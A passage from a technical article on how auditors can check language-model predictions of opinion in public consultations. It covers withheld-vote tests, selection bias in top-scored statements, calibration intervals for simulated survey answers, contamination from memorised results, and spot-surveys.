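An operator can use this guarantee to see how prediction errors affect the list, and the process runs without anyone knowing β. But calculating how strong the guarantee is in a particular consultation requires β, the largest error for any person and any possible statement, including statements nobody has written. One very wrong prediction about one volunteer is enough to raise it. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o offers no guarantee on its answers, and when they used it to predict the same ratings by two methods, the results correlated only weakly. Comparing predictions with real answers can reveal typical errors and how often large ones occur, but not the largest error among answers that nobody has given.

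## Tests on withheld answers

An operator can test its model on votes it already has. It removes some of them, the *withheld answers*, from the matrix, trains the model on the rest, and compares the model's predictions with the withheld answers. In the running example, the operator might withhold 3,000 of its 20,000 votes. If the model predicts 2,250 of them correctly, its accuracy is 75%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. The test requires no new survey, and an auditor who has the matrix can repeat it by withholding different votes.

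The 75% applies to votes like the ones the operator withheld. Whether it also applies to the predictions the operator publishes depends first on which votes those were.

### Which votes to hide

If the operator hides 3,000 votes at random, then for a typical hidden vote the model still has about 85 votes by other people on the same statement and about 17 other votes by the same person. It has roughly as much information when it predicts the empty cells under existing statements. To imitate the new statement on medical sources, the operator has to hide every vote on a statement. To imitate people outside the consultation, the operator has to hide every vote by a person and leave the model only that person's demographic details.

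Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014), in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, compared these designs on a similar table, which records how strongly drugs act on proteins. One of their datasets has 1,421 drugs and 156 proteins, which is close to the shape of a consultation if drugs stand for people and proteins for statements. The researchers took pairs of measurements with different values and counted how often the model put the two in the right order, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

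| What the tester hides | Empty cell it imitates | Pairs in the right order (drug data) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | A volunteer and an existing statement | 79.3% |
| All cells for some people (drugs) | Someone else and an existing statement | 73.6% |
| All cells for some statements (proteins) | A volunteer and the new statement | 66.6% |
| Both at once | Someone else and the new statement | 59.2% |

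The data and the type of model were the same in every row, so an operator could report a score of 79% or 59% depending on what it chose to withhold. The percentages themselves don't carry over to opinions. The order of the two middle rows depends on the ratio of drugs to proteins in the dataset. In a dataset with far more proteins than drugs, new proteins were easier to predict than new drugs.

Hiding people and statements together uses up a lot of data. Pahikkala and colleagues divided the rows and the columns into thirds, giving nine blocks, and tested the model on one block at a time. They trained it on the four blocks that shared no rows or columns with the test block and discarded the other four. In the example, this would leave about 8,900 votes for training and 2,200 for testing. The smaller training set can make the model look somewhat worse than it is.

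Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, made a similar comparison for public opinion using the General Social Survey, which has asked representative samples of Americans about their views since 1972. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, with the answers reduced to two options. Their model combines the text of a question, encoded by the small language model Alpaca-7B, with what it has learned about each respondent and survey year. They hid a tenth of the data at a time, in three ways.

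| What Kim and Lee hid | Pairs of individual answers in the right order | Approval rates within 5 points of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 86.8% | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 70.1% | 17.5% |

The first two rows barely differ on individual answers but differ by 18 points on approval rates. When only random answers are missing, the model can learn a question's approval rate from the 90% that remain, so this design hardly tests its ability to estimate one. The test in the last row is closest to the operator's case, a new statement, and only 34.3% of its estimates were accurate to within 10 points.

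Alpaca-7B is far weaker than current models, and two older language models did worse than it on entirely hidden questions, so a stronger model might do better. Kim and Lee also gave GPT-4o a description of each respondent that included the ten answers most closely related to the hidden one. GPT-4o predicted 70.3% of individual answers correctly, compared with 67.2% for their own model. They did not report approval rates for GPT-4o.

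Hiding every vote on a statement may still leave too much information if the matrix contains a near-copy of it. *Beyond unseen entities* (Ru, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in drug research, where a drug that is new to the model may have almost the same structure as one in the training data. The paper recommends reporting how similar the test cases are to the training cases, alongside accuracy. For a consultation, the auditor could measure how close the medical-sources statement is in meaning to its nearest neighbour among the 200, and score the model on withheld statements whose nearest neighbours are about equally close. If the medical-sources statement has no close neighbour, the operator should hide whole clusters of similar statements.

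If a prediction for June uses votes from March, the closest test is to hide the most recent votes and predict them from earlier ones. Kim and Lee's estimates for a hidden year were off by 3.4 points on average when the model had answers to the same question from earlier and later years, and by 4.9 points when it had only earlier ones.

A language model may also have been trained on the withheld answers. Removing a vote from the matrix doesn't remove it from the model's training data, and several Polis consultations are freely available online. Kim and Lee checked for this with the 2021 survey, whose answers came too late to be in the training data of the models they used. Predictions for hidden questions were not significantly worse that year. An auditor who tests a newer model on an old public dataset can't assume that training on the answers had no effect on the model's predictions.

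### Predicting ratings of abortion statements

Fish and colleagues used withheld answers to test their discriminative query, the GPT-4o prompt from their abortion survey. Each of the 100 participants had rated how well five statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers left one rating out of the prompt, kept the participant's other four, and asked the model to predict the missing one. They repeated this for every rating, which produced 500 predictions.

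This test resembles the harder case of predicting a known person's opinion of a new statement, as in the operator's claim about its 1,000 volunteers. It looks like a test on random cells, but the prompt contains nothing about other participants, so the model has no ratings of the withheld statement to use.

The mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and real ratings, was 0.93 points. If the real ratings were spread evenly over the seven-point scale, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.7. Fish and colleagues cared more about the order of the ratings, because their process for choosing statements depends only on which ratings are higher. The model correctly ordered 86.7% of the pairs whose real ratings differed, counting tied predictions as half right. It rarely got the order wrong when the real ratings were more than one step apart.

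A model could do fairly well on this measure by recognising popular statements, or people who give high ratings to everything. Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation twice, ruling out one of these shortcuts each time. The model ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly when both ratings were of the same statement, and 87.4% when both came from the same participant. They conclude that the model had learned which people like which statements.

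The two checks don't quite prove this. A model could beat 50% on both using only how generous each person was, for the first check, and how popular each statement was, for the second. But such a model seems unlikely to reach 83% on the first check. The five statements took different positions on abortion, so people who rated one highly would often have rated another low.

Predicting the order of the ratings correctly is not enough to estimate an approval rate. If every prediction were one point too high, the order would still be perfect, but an operator who counts ratings of 4 and above as approval would count too many people. The average predictions roughly matched the real ratings, but the 500 predictions concern only five statements, so they gave five chances to see the model overrate a statement among participants in general. GPT-4o also wrote these statements, with instructions to make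 them broadly appealing. People probably have firmer views on abortion than on whether an AI assistant should name its sources. Fish and colleagues later put their final list of statements to a new sample of people, but the evidence for the individual predictions comes from these five statements.

### Accurate votes and distorted totals

Lequeu and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether models that predict withheld votes well also give an accurate picture of the whole consultation. They used fourteen consultations, seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, and randomly split each one's votes into 70% for training, 15% for choosing the model's settings (validation) and 15% for the final test. In the example, that would be 14,000, 3,000 and 3,000 votes. Because the split is random, the study covers only the top row of the drug table, where the model has other votes by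 the same person and other votes on the same statement.

They compared several kinds of model:

- Collaborative filtering predicts a vote from people with similar voting records, or from statements that attracted similar votes.
- The nearest-neighbour method looks for the statement closest in meaning among those the person has voted on, and copies that vote.
- Factorisation machines learn a list of numbers for each person and each statement. Remesh's STUMP is one of them.
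- SBGCL is a neural network that treats people and statements as points in a network and votes as positive or negative links between them.
- Qwen3-8B, a language model, reads a list of the person's votes and predicts the next one. They ran it on only three consultations, because the one on the future of Europe would have required about 250 million predictions.

*Balanced accuracy* measures how well a model predicts individual votes:

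$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{approvals predicted correctly}}{\text{all real approvals}}+\frac{\text{rejections predicted correctly}}{\text{all real rejections}}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is more informative than ordinary accuracy because most votes are approvals. In the Polis data that *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* analyses, 56.3% of responses are approvals, 27.3% disapprovals and 16.4% neutral. A model that always predicted approval would be right about 67% of the non-neutral votes, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

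The *approval rate hit ratio* concerns whole statements. Lequeu and colleagues first calculate a 95% confidence interval for each statement's approval rate from the recorded votes. They then fill in the missing votes with the model's predictions and check whether the approval rate in the completed column falls inside the interval. With *T* for the set of statements, *V*<sub>obs</sub> for the recorded votes, *V̂* for the completed matrix and AR for the approval rate, the hit ratio is the share of statements that pass:

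$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{AR}(t\mid \hat V)\in \mathrm{CI}_{0.95}(t\mid V_{\mathrm{obs}})\right]$$

For the existing statement with 70 approvals among 100 votes, the interval runs from 60.4% to 78.1%. The completed column passes if the model predicts that between 535 and 711 of the 900 silent volunteers would approve.

*Consensus distortion* checks the approval rates of groups, such as age groups or supporters of different parties. For each statement it takes the group whose approval rate the model gets most wrong:

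$$\mathrm{CD}(t)=\max_{c}\left|\mathrm{AR}(t\mid c,\hat V)-\mathrm{AR}(t\mid c,V)\right|$$

Here *c* is a group and *V* stands for the real votes. The study uses the withheld votes for *V*. The result for a consultation is the average over its statements. Suppose 80% of the 400 volunteers in opinion group A approve a statement, and 47% of the 600 in group B do. A model that predicts 60% in both groups gets the total right, but the distortion is 20 points because its predictions don't show the disagreement between the groups.

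*Community stability* asks whether people who voted alike still belong together after the model has filled the gaps. Lequeu and colleagues sort everyone with at least ten votes into groups, first using the recorded votes and then using the completed matrix with the same number of groups. They compare the two results with the adjusted Rand index:

$$\frac{S-E}{M-E}$$

*S* is the number of pairs of people who share a group both times, *E* is the value of *S* expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the number of pairs sharing a group before and the number sharing one after. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

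Balanced accuracy was a poor guide to the other three measures. Across all combinations of model and consultation, it explained 5% of the variation (R²) in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability, and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but ranked fifth on the hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Combining very different consultations could hide a closer relationship within each one, but SBGCL's rankings also suggest that the relationship is weak. Lequeu and colleagues judged STUMP the best compromise.

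No model had a hit ratio above 0.95 in any consultation. The best average consensus distortion was 21.7 points, and the best average community stability was 0.229. Giving the models more votes per person improved balanced accuracy and consensus distortion but left the hit ratio and community stability largely unchanged, so Lequeu and colleagues suspect that the poor results come from the models themselves as well as from the shortage of votes.

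Converting probabilities into yes-or-no predictions is one likely reason why accurately predicted votes can add up to wrong totals. Suppose a model can't tell the 900 silent volunteers apart and correctly gives each a 60% chance of approving. The most accurate prediction for each volunteer is approval, but with the 70 recorded approvals this gives an approval rate of 97%. Adding the probabilities to the recorded approvals gives 610, or 61%. The completed matrices in the study contain only approvals and rejections, whereas Kim and Lee add up probabilities, with a correction for approval rates near 0 or 100%. An auditor should ask which method the operator used to get its 72%.

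The figures for groups and communities probably overstate the damage. Consensus distortion is averaged over three consultations with demographic data, two of which, both from Remesh, have only about six votes per statement. Withholding 15% of votes leaves an average of less than one test vote per statement in those two. The study leaves out some statements and all groups with fewer than 25 members, but many of the remaining comparisons must still involve very few votes. If a group has only one withheld vote, a wrong prediction counts as a distortion of 100 points. For community stability, groups based on ten votes per person are themselves uncertain, so some of the changes after completion may be improvements.

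### When the recorded votes are the yardstick

The hit ratio is based on the assumption that the recorded votes are a fair sample of everyone in the consultation. In that case, the true approval rate lies inside the interval for at least about 95% of statements, so a perfect model would score at least about 0.95. If the sample is biased, even a perfect model can miss the interval. Suppose the 100 people who voted on the existing statement were unusually favourable, and true approval among the 1,000 volunteers is 55%. A model that predicted every silent volunteer correctly would produce a completed column with 55% approval. This is below the interval's lower limit of 60.4%, so it would count as a miss.

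Conversely, a model can score 1.0 without any information about the silent volunteers if it copies each statement's recorded approval rate, for instance by predicting approval for 630 randomly chosen people out of the 900. Its predictions then reproduce any bias in the votes exactly. So a high hit ratio shows agreement with the people who voted, and a low one can come from a bad model, biased votes or both.

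An auditor can also compare predicted and real approval on the withheld votes alone. These come from the same kind of voters as the rest of the recorded votes, so a good model should match them even if the voters are unrepresentative. A model that fails this test is inaccurate. If it passes but misses the interval after completion, it is predicting that the silent volunteers differ from the voters, and the auditor can't tell from the withheld votes whether that is correct.

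The same problem affects every test on withheld answers, because an operator can only withhold votes that people cast. *Two-Way Latent Grouping Model for User Preference Prediction* (2012) uses data from the British parliament for 1997, with 514,983 votes on 1,272 issues. About 40% of the possible votes are missing because members were absent or had tactical reasons not to take a side. Hiding some of the recorded votes tests how well a model predicts the votes of members who chose to vote. A member who stayed away to avoid opposing her party might have voted differently than her record suggests.

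In a consultation, the people who cast the most votes also have the most influence on the test result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 volunteers cast 110 votes each and the other 900 cast 10 each, again 20,000 in total. These 100 people cast 55% of the votes, so they account for about 55% of a random selection of withheld votes but only 5% of the empty cells. If the model is right 80% of the time for them and 65% for everyone else, it will score 73% on the withheld votes and only 66% on the empty cells.

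The auditor can correct for this by giving less weight to withheld votes from busy people, or by reporting accuracy separately for people with few and many votes. Both methods also work for other recorded traits. Kim and Lee found that their model was less accurate for racial minorities, for people with less education or income, and for political independents than for strong partisans. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for not voting, such as feeling unsure about a statement. Without an assumption about those reasons, the auditor has only the wide bounds from the previous section.

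Kim and Lee also tested their model on artificial gaps, including some where whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself. The model did better than two standard methods in every case. This is useful evidence about the patterns they simulated, but an operator doesn't know which pattern its own gaps follow.

A model that closely reproduces one survey can still miss another poll's results by more than 10 points, because even a representative survey can differ that much from other polls. When Kim and Lee matched survey questions with polls by other organisations that asked the same thing in the same year, the real results differed by 11.2 points on average. Imperfect matches may explain some of this gap, because a language model was used to confirm that the questions were equivalent. For years in which only the other organisations had asked a question, the prediction model's estimates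 missed the poll results by 12.0 points, hardly more than the gap between the real results.

### Statements chosen for their predicted scores

Withheld votes are usually on ordinary statements, but operators often publish the statements their model rates highest. Konya and colleagues scored each response about AI assistants by the lowest predicted agreement in any demographic group, *b<sub>i</sub>* = min(*a<sub>i1</sub>*, …, *a<sub>iN</sub>*), and used the highest-scoring responses to write policy clauses. A response can score highly because people like it or because the model overrates it, so the highest-scoring responses will include more than their share of overrated ones, even if the model's errors average zero.

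The effect can be large. Suppose an operator has 200 drafts, all with a true approval rate of 60%, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score stays below *x* only if all 200 scores do, which has the probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x-60}{10}\right)^{200}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. This equals one half when *x* is 87. The operator would typically publish a predicted approval rate of about 87% for a statement that 60% approve. A test on randomly chosen withheld statements would give no warning, because it would correctly report an average error of zero and a typical miss of about 8 points.

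The top score rises with the number of drafts. With 10,000 drafts it would be about 98%, which matters if a language model keeps rewriting a statement to raise its predicted approval. The effect is smaller when similar drafts share errors. If the 200 drafts were variants of ten ideas, and the predictions had the same error for every variant of an idea, the top score would be about 75%. An error that is the same for all drafts makes every score wrong but doesn't change which draft scores highest.

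Real drafts differ in popularity, so choosing the top one also finds a better statement. If true approval rates follow a bell curve around 60% with standard deviation τ, and the prediction errors have standard deviation σ, the expected true rate of a draft with the score *x* is

$$60+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-60)$$

If τ = 5 and σ = 10, the best of 200 drafts would typically score 90%, but its expected true rate would be 66%. If τ = 10 and σ = 5, the top score would typically still be 90%, but the expected true rate would be 84%. An operator that has estimated τ and σ by hiding whole statements can use this formula to correct its scores, provided the new drafts resemble the old statements.

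Konya and colleagues' scoring rule makes the direction of the error harder to predict. Taking the lowest figure among several groups tends to understate agreement, because that figure is more likely to come from a group whose agreement the model underestimates. Choosing the highest-scoring responses tends to overstate agreement. Their published support figures avoid both problems because they come from a new vote on the final text.

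An operator who has no new vote to check against can still test the effect of picking the highest-scoring statement. The operator hides all votes on 40 of the 200 existing statements, has the model score them, picks the highest and compares its score with the real votes. Repeating this for each fifth of the statements gives five comparisons, which is a small number. The best of 40 is also less overrated than the best of 200. If all the statements are equally popular, the first is overrated by about 21 points and the second by about 27. But a large gap in the same direction in all five comparisons would be a clear warning.

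Choosing among models has the same effect on their accuracy scores. Pahikkala and colleagues point out that once a researcher has used a test score to choose a model's settings, the score no longer reliably estimates how well the chosen model predicts. In one experiment, they trained a model on 500 drug–protein pairs and used its test score to select its inputs. The score soon greatly overstated the model's accuracy on 10,000 separate pairs. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of withheld answers and measuring its accuracy on another, as Lequeu and colleagues did with their validation and test votes.

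The auditor therefore needs the operator's records of how many models it tried and how many drafts it scored before publishing the 72%. If the medical-sources statement was the only draft, the auditor doesn't need to correct for selection. If it was the best of 200, the error measured on ordinary withheld statements understates the error to expect in the 72%.

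## Estimating error on a new question from questions already answered

Results that include inferred votes lack a margin of error, which Goldberg and colleagues called "the confidence problem". They described language models' predictions of individual votes as well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance of approval turn out to be approvals. But a model can be well calibrated over many statements and still overestimate nearly everyone's chance of approving one of them.

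The usual polling formula accounts only for chance in choosing respondents. If the operator treated its 1,000 predicted votes as real ones, the formula would put a margin of 2.8 points around the 72%. But if the model overrates the medical-sources statement, all 1,000 predictions share that mistake, which the margin doesn't include. The operator could use a language model to simulate a million respondents, which would shrink the margin to less than 0.1 points without reducing the mistake.

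Because nobody has answered the new statement, an operator has to estimate the prediction's error from *calibration questions*, which real people have already answered. The operator can measure the errors on those questions and use them to set a margin for the new statement.

### Choosing how many simulated answers to count

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025, revised June 2026), Huang, Wu and Wang do this by limiting how many simulated answers an operator may count. The interval narrows as the operator counts more answers. The method uses the calibration questions to find how narrow the interval can become before it misses the human results too often.

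Suppose the operator wants an interval for its claim about the whole country. It finds 100 past survey questions about technology, each with answers from a large random sample of residents. It has the model answer every question 2,000 times, each time in the role of a different resident. For any one question, let *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* be the share of approvals among the first *k* simulated answers. The interval is

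$$I(k)=\bar y_k \pm z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

α is the share of misses the operator will tolerate, and *z* is 1.96 when α = 5%. With *C* = 1, this would be the ordinary polling formula, which gives too narrow an interval because even a slight bias in the model can push the success rate below 95% at every value of *k*. Huang and colleagues therefore require *C* to be greater than 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

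The operator then counts how often the intervals miss. With *m* calibration questions, and *ȳ<sub>j</sub>* for the approval rate among the real people who answered question *j*, the miss rate is

$$G(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\left[\bar y_j\notin I_j(k)\right]$$

and the chosen number of simulated answers is

$$\hat k=\max\{k: G(i)\le \alpha/2 \text{ for all } i\le k\}$$

The threshold is α/2 because the human results are samples. A survey result is about equally likely to fall above or below the true approval rate. So when an interval misses the true rate, the survey result has about a 50% chance of being even further from the interval, which then misses it too. The operator sees at least roughly half of the real misses, so it must keep the observed miss rate below half the rate it will tolerate. With 100 questions and α = 5%, it can accept at most two observed misses.

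Suppose for simplicity that the model's simulated approval rate is 72% on each of 100 calibration questions, and that this rate has no sampling error. The human results differ from 72% by 25, 20, 15, 14 and 13 points on the five worst questions, by 4 to 12 points on another 55, and by less than 3 points on the other 40.

| Simulated answers counted (*k*) | Interval around 72% | Misses among 100 questions |
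|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44–100% | 0 |
| 50 | 54–90% | 2 |
| 68 | 57–87% | 2 |
| 69 | 57–87% | 3 |
| 100 | 60–84% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 68–76% | 60 |

The operator stops at 68. If the model also predicts 72% for the new statement, the interval is 57 to 87%. Its half-width of 15 points is the third-largest gap on the calibration questions, because the rule lets the operator disregard only the two largest. The interval supports a claim of majority approval but is far too wide to rank this statement against a draft predicted to get 68%.

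### How many people the model is worth

In the example, *k*/*C* is 34, and the ordinary formula gives the same margin for a survey of 34 real people. Huang and colleagues call this number the effective human sample size. They compare the model to a call centre with a hidden staff of κ real people, drawn at random from the population. Each simulated answer comes from one of these people, so a caller can learn only what those κ people think, however often they call. If a model worked this way, *k*/*C* would be roughly κ or higher.

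No such staff exists, of course, but the number also has a meaning without the analogy. Write μ for the true approval rate and μ<sup>syn</sup> for the rate that the simulated answers settle on. The discrepancy on a question is

$$\Delta=\frac{(\mu-\mu^{\text{syn}})^2}{\mu^{\text{syn}}(1-\mu^{\text{syn}})}$$

and *k*/*C* is approximately *z*² divided by a high percentile of Δ over the questions. For a gap of 15 points at 72%, Δ is 0.11, and 1.96²/0.11 is about 34. Halving the gap would quadruple the number.

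Huang and colleagues tested eight language models on opinion surveys and school mathematics. The opinion data came from 385 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with at least 400 answers. They scored the five answer options from −1 to 1 and estimated the average score. For the 412 multiple-choice mathematics questions, answered mostly by 11-year-olds, the researchers estimated the share of pupils who got each one right. They chose *k* on a random 60% of the questions, checked the intervals on the other 40%, and repeated this 100 times.

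The miss rates were close to or below the target for every model, at targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20%. At the 5% target, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on the opinion questions, more than any other model, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On mathematics, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the eight, ranked below GPT-3.5 Turbo on opinions, so an operator can't assume that a newer model should get a narrower interval. All eight models are now old. The result also depends on the prompt, so the operator has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

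The figure of 58 is easy to misread, because the experiments used a more cautious interval than the formula above. Its half-width is

$$s_k\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln(4/\alpha)}{k}}+\frac{7CM\ln(4/\alpha)}{3(k-1)}$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and *M* is the length of the scale, here 2. For 58 people, *k* is 116. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is 0.6, the half-width comes to 0.59 on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. The ordinary polling formula gives 0.15 for 58 real people, and it would give 0.59 for about four. GPT-4o is worth 58 people only if the same cautious formula is applied to them too. An auditor should therefore ask for the interval itself, and for the formula behind it, as well as the number of people.

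Such an interval can be too wide to be useful, as a related method shows. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) measures a model's errors on 200 calibration questions and uses them to give intervals for 35 others. At confidence levels of 80, 90 and 95%, the correction for limited calibration data made every interval as wide as the whole scale, so no result could fall outside it.

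### What the 95% refers to

Huang and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true approval rate with a probability of at least about

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{2/m}$$

when survey results are equally likely to fall above and below the truth. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model simply gets a wide interval. It is weak when there are few calibration questions. With 100 of them and α = 5%, the guaranteed minimum is 81%, and raising it to 94% would take 20,000. The experiments did much better than this minimum, but an operator who advertises 95% on the strength of 100 questions is relying on those experiments as well as on the proof.

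The probability is an average over questions drawn at random from the same source as the calibration questions, so the intervals can be right much less often for some kinds of question. Suppose the operator will publish predictions for 1,000 new questions, 900 on familiar subjects and 100 on new issues in AI. If the intervals are right for 891 of the familiar questions and 59 of the new ones, they are right for 950 in total, which matches the advertised 95% even though the rate for new AI issues is only 59%. The theorem allows this, and the medical-sources statement could belong to either group.

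Calibration can't provide coverage for one particular statement, which would be a stronger property. An operator can get closer by calibrating only on questions about AI, but this leaves fewer questions. With 20 questions, the guaranteed minimum is 63%.

Even the average depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new statement was chosen in the same way as the 100 calibration questions. There are reasons to doubt this for a newly drafted statement on AI. Pollsters tend to ask neutrally worded questions about issues that have been in the news for some time, while the operator of a consultation drafts a statement that it hopes people will approve, on an issue that the consultation may be the first to raise. And if the operator picked the statement from 200 drafts for its high predicted score, rather than at random, the calibration questions understate the likely error, just as ordinary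 withheld statements do.

The experiments don't show whether exchangeability holds in practice, because Huang and colleagues arranged for it to hold. From 1,442 Pew questions, they kept those with five options in a clear order, selected the 400 whose texts were closest to the average text, and removed 15 with faulty options. Dividing these questions at random ensures that the test questions resemble the calibration questions. A harder test would be to calibrate on every topic except one and count the misses on the topic left out. An auditor can run this test on any calibration set that covers several topics.

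### Whether error carries over to other topics

Recent comparisons suggest that a model's error can vary greatly between sets of questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the same prompts for two surveys. Ten questions, from the General Social Survey, covered American social attitudes. The other 16, from the World Values Survey, covered values such as religiosity and views of immigration in 63 countries. The table shows how far the models' overall distributions of answers were from the real ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). The single-answer prompt asks the model to reply as one person, and the distribution prompt asks it for the probability of each option.

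| Model | US attitudes, single answer | World values, single answer | US attitudes, distribution | World values, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.382 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.274 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.293 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.232 | 0.023 | mostly invalid replies |

With the single-answer prompt, the divergence on world values was three to four times as large as on US attitudes. An operator that had calibrated on the US questions would have published intervals much too narrow for the world-values questions. Predictions of individual answers were also worse. The researchers compared them with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. The best models did about as well as the table on US attitudes, but all four models fell 13.9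 to 21.8 percentage points short of it on world values with the single-answer prompt.

Topic is only one possible cause, because the two surveys also differ in population and many of the World Values questions have longer answer scales. Whether error carries over from one group of people to another is a separate question. But a new consultation statement may differ from old survey questions in several of these ways at once, so the combined effect matters to an operator even if the topic's share is unknown.

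If error depends on the question in a regular way, the operator could predict it and widen the interval where necessary. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tried to predict the error of GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions. The real answers came from about 60,000 Americans in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. The researchers divided people into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender and asked the model to predict the distribution of each group's answers. Its estimate of a group's mean answer was off by about 15% of the answer scale on average, and by 85% in the worst case.

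They then trained a statistical model to predict the size of the error from the text of the question, the group and the prompt, and tested it on questions it had not seen. It explained 53% of the variation in how well the whole distribution matched, but only 27% of the variation in the error of the mean, which is the relevant measure for approval rates. When GPT-4o mini simulated one person at a time, the statistical model's predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average error in every case. An operator that asks for whole distributions may therefore be able to flag some risky questions in advance. But all 84 questions came from one survey, so the study doesn't show that the warning would work for statements from other sources.

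Simulating one person at a time can also make the interval too narrow. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often chose the same option in all 20 repetitions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that on 40 of 133 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, the model's predictions gave no useful information about how respondents' answers differed. The 40 included five of the eight questions about Ukraine, seven of the nine about Gaza and the one about the 2024 presidential vote, and on some of these the model gave almost the same answer for everyone. If every simulated person approves a new statement, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The interval is therefore narrowest where the model's predictions are least informative about how people differ. The more cautious formula avoids this extreme because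 its second term doesn't depend on the spread of the answers. An auditor should still compare the spread for the new statement with the spread on the calibration questions.

The setting in which people answer may matter too. In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2026) had models predict the results of 3,918 polls from the social media platforms Reddit and Weibo, half of them translations of the other half. Other researchers had trained three of the models further on survey results to make them better at predicting opinion, but all three did worse than the general-purpose versions. A perfect match scores 1, and assigning every option the same share scores 0.701. The survey-trained Llama 2 13B scored 0.774 and the ordinary chat version 0.807. For Llama 3 70B, the scores were 0.805 and 0.844.

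The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey-trained models started from raw versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so survey training may not explain some of the gap. The result is still a reason not to calibrate on survey questions alone. A model trained on surveys should do well on other survey questions, and calibrating on those would produce a narrow interval that may be too narrow for a consultation platform. Mao and colleagues also found that models did worse on technology, the category that includes polls about AI, than on social issues or lifestyle.

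### When the model may remember the results

Calibration, like a test on withheld answers, can fail if the model's training data included the answers, which is possible because pollsters publish their results. The model may then reproduce a published result even if it cannot predict opinion, and its error on that question will be smaller than on a new statement, which has no result to reproduce.

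The test can still mislead the operator when the model has forgotten or never seen a few of the results. Suppose the model has memorized 90 of the 100 calibration results almost exactly. The rule allows two misses, and both could be among the other ten questions. The interval would then pass the test despite missing 20% of the results the model had to predict.

Asking a model whether it remembers a survey result is not a reliable way to find out. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), researchers named a survey and a question and asked three models for the published figure, allowing "unknown" as a reply. The models declined in all 180 attempts. But when the researchers asked for an estimate's source without naming the survey, the models identified the right survey or organisation in 30 of 90 replies, all about British and European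 surveys. For the American questions, they never identified the right source and often credited the Pew Research Center instead. Yet on one set of those American questions, their error was less than a third that of the best constant guess. They may have estimated well, but the probes don't rule out that they recalled a national figure and adjusted it for the group.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had memorised well-known psychological questionnaires, with stronger signs for two that researchers cite more often. This finding is about the questions, though, and a model can memorise those without having learned how a population answered them.

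Comparing a survey's publication date with the end of a model's training data helps show whether the model could have memorized the results, but it is not conclusive. Gong and colleagues used survey results published in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023, so they acknowledge that the data may include summaries of the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used recent survey years partly to reduce this risk. An operator can reduce it further by calibrating only on results published after the model's training data end. If the error is larger on those questions, the model may have memorized the older results, but the recent questions may also concern newer issues that are harder to predict. These questions also stop being useful for the next model, because its training data will probably include the results.

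The operator in the example can also use its own 200 statements as calibration questions, provided it hides all votes on each statement before the model predicts it. If it has never published the votes, no language model can have seen them during training. The statements also share a subject and a format with the new one, which makes exchangeability more plausible than with old survey questions. However, the votes are an imperfect measure of the volunteers' opinions, because only about 100 people voted on each statement and they were not a random sample of the volunteers. Even with a random sample of that size, the measured approval for a statement with 70% true approval would typically be off by four or five percentage points. The method would count this noise as the model's error and widen the interval. The votes also don't directly measure opinion in the rest of the country. To calibrate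 its national claim without relying on old published results, the operator would have to commission new survey questions and finalize the model's predictions before anyone answers them.

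## Spot-surveys: asking a random sample of people after the predictions are fixed

An auditor can also test predictions about the medical-sources statement itself. After the operator finalizes its predictions for the 1,000 volunteers, the auditor asks a random sample of them about the statement. This is a *spot-survey*, a new survey that checks predictions using randomly chosen people, statements or both. It costs more than reusing old questions, but the auditor no longer has to assume that the new statement resembles old ones.

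### What random selection adds

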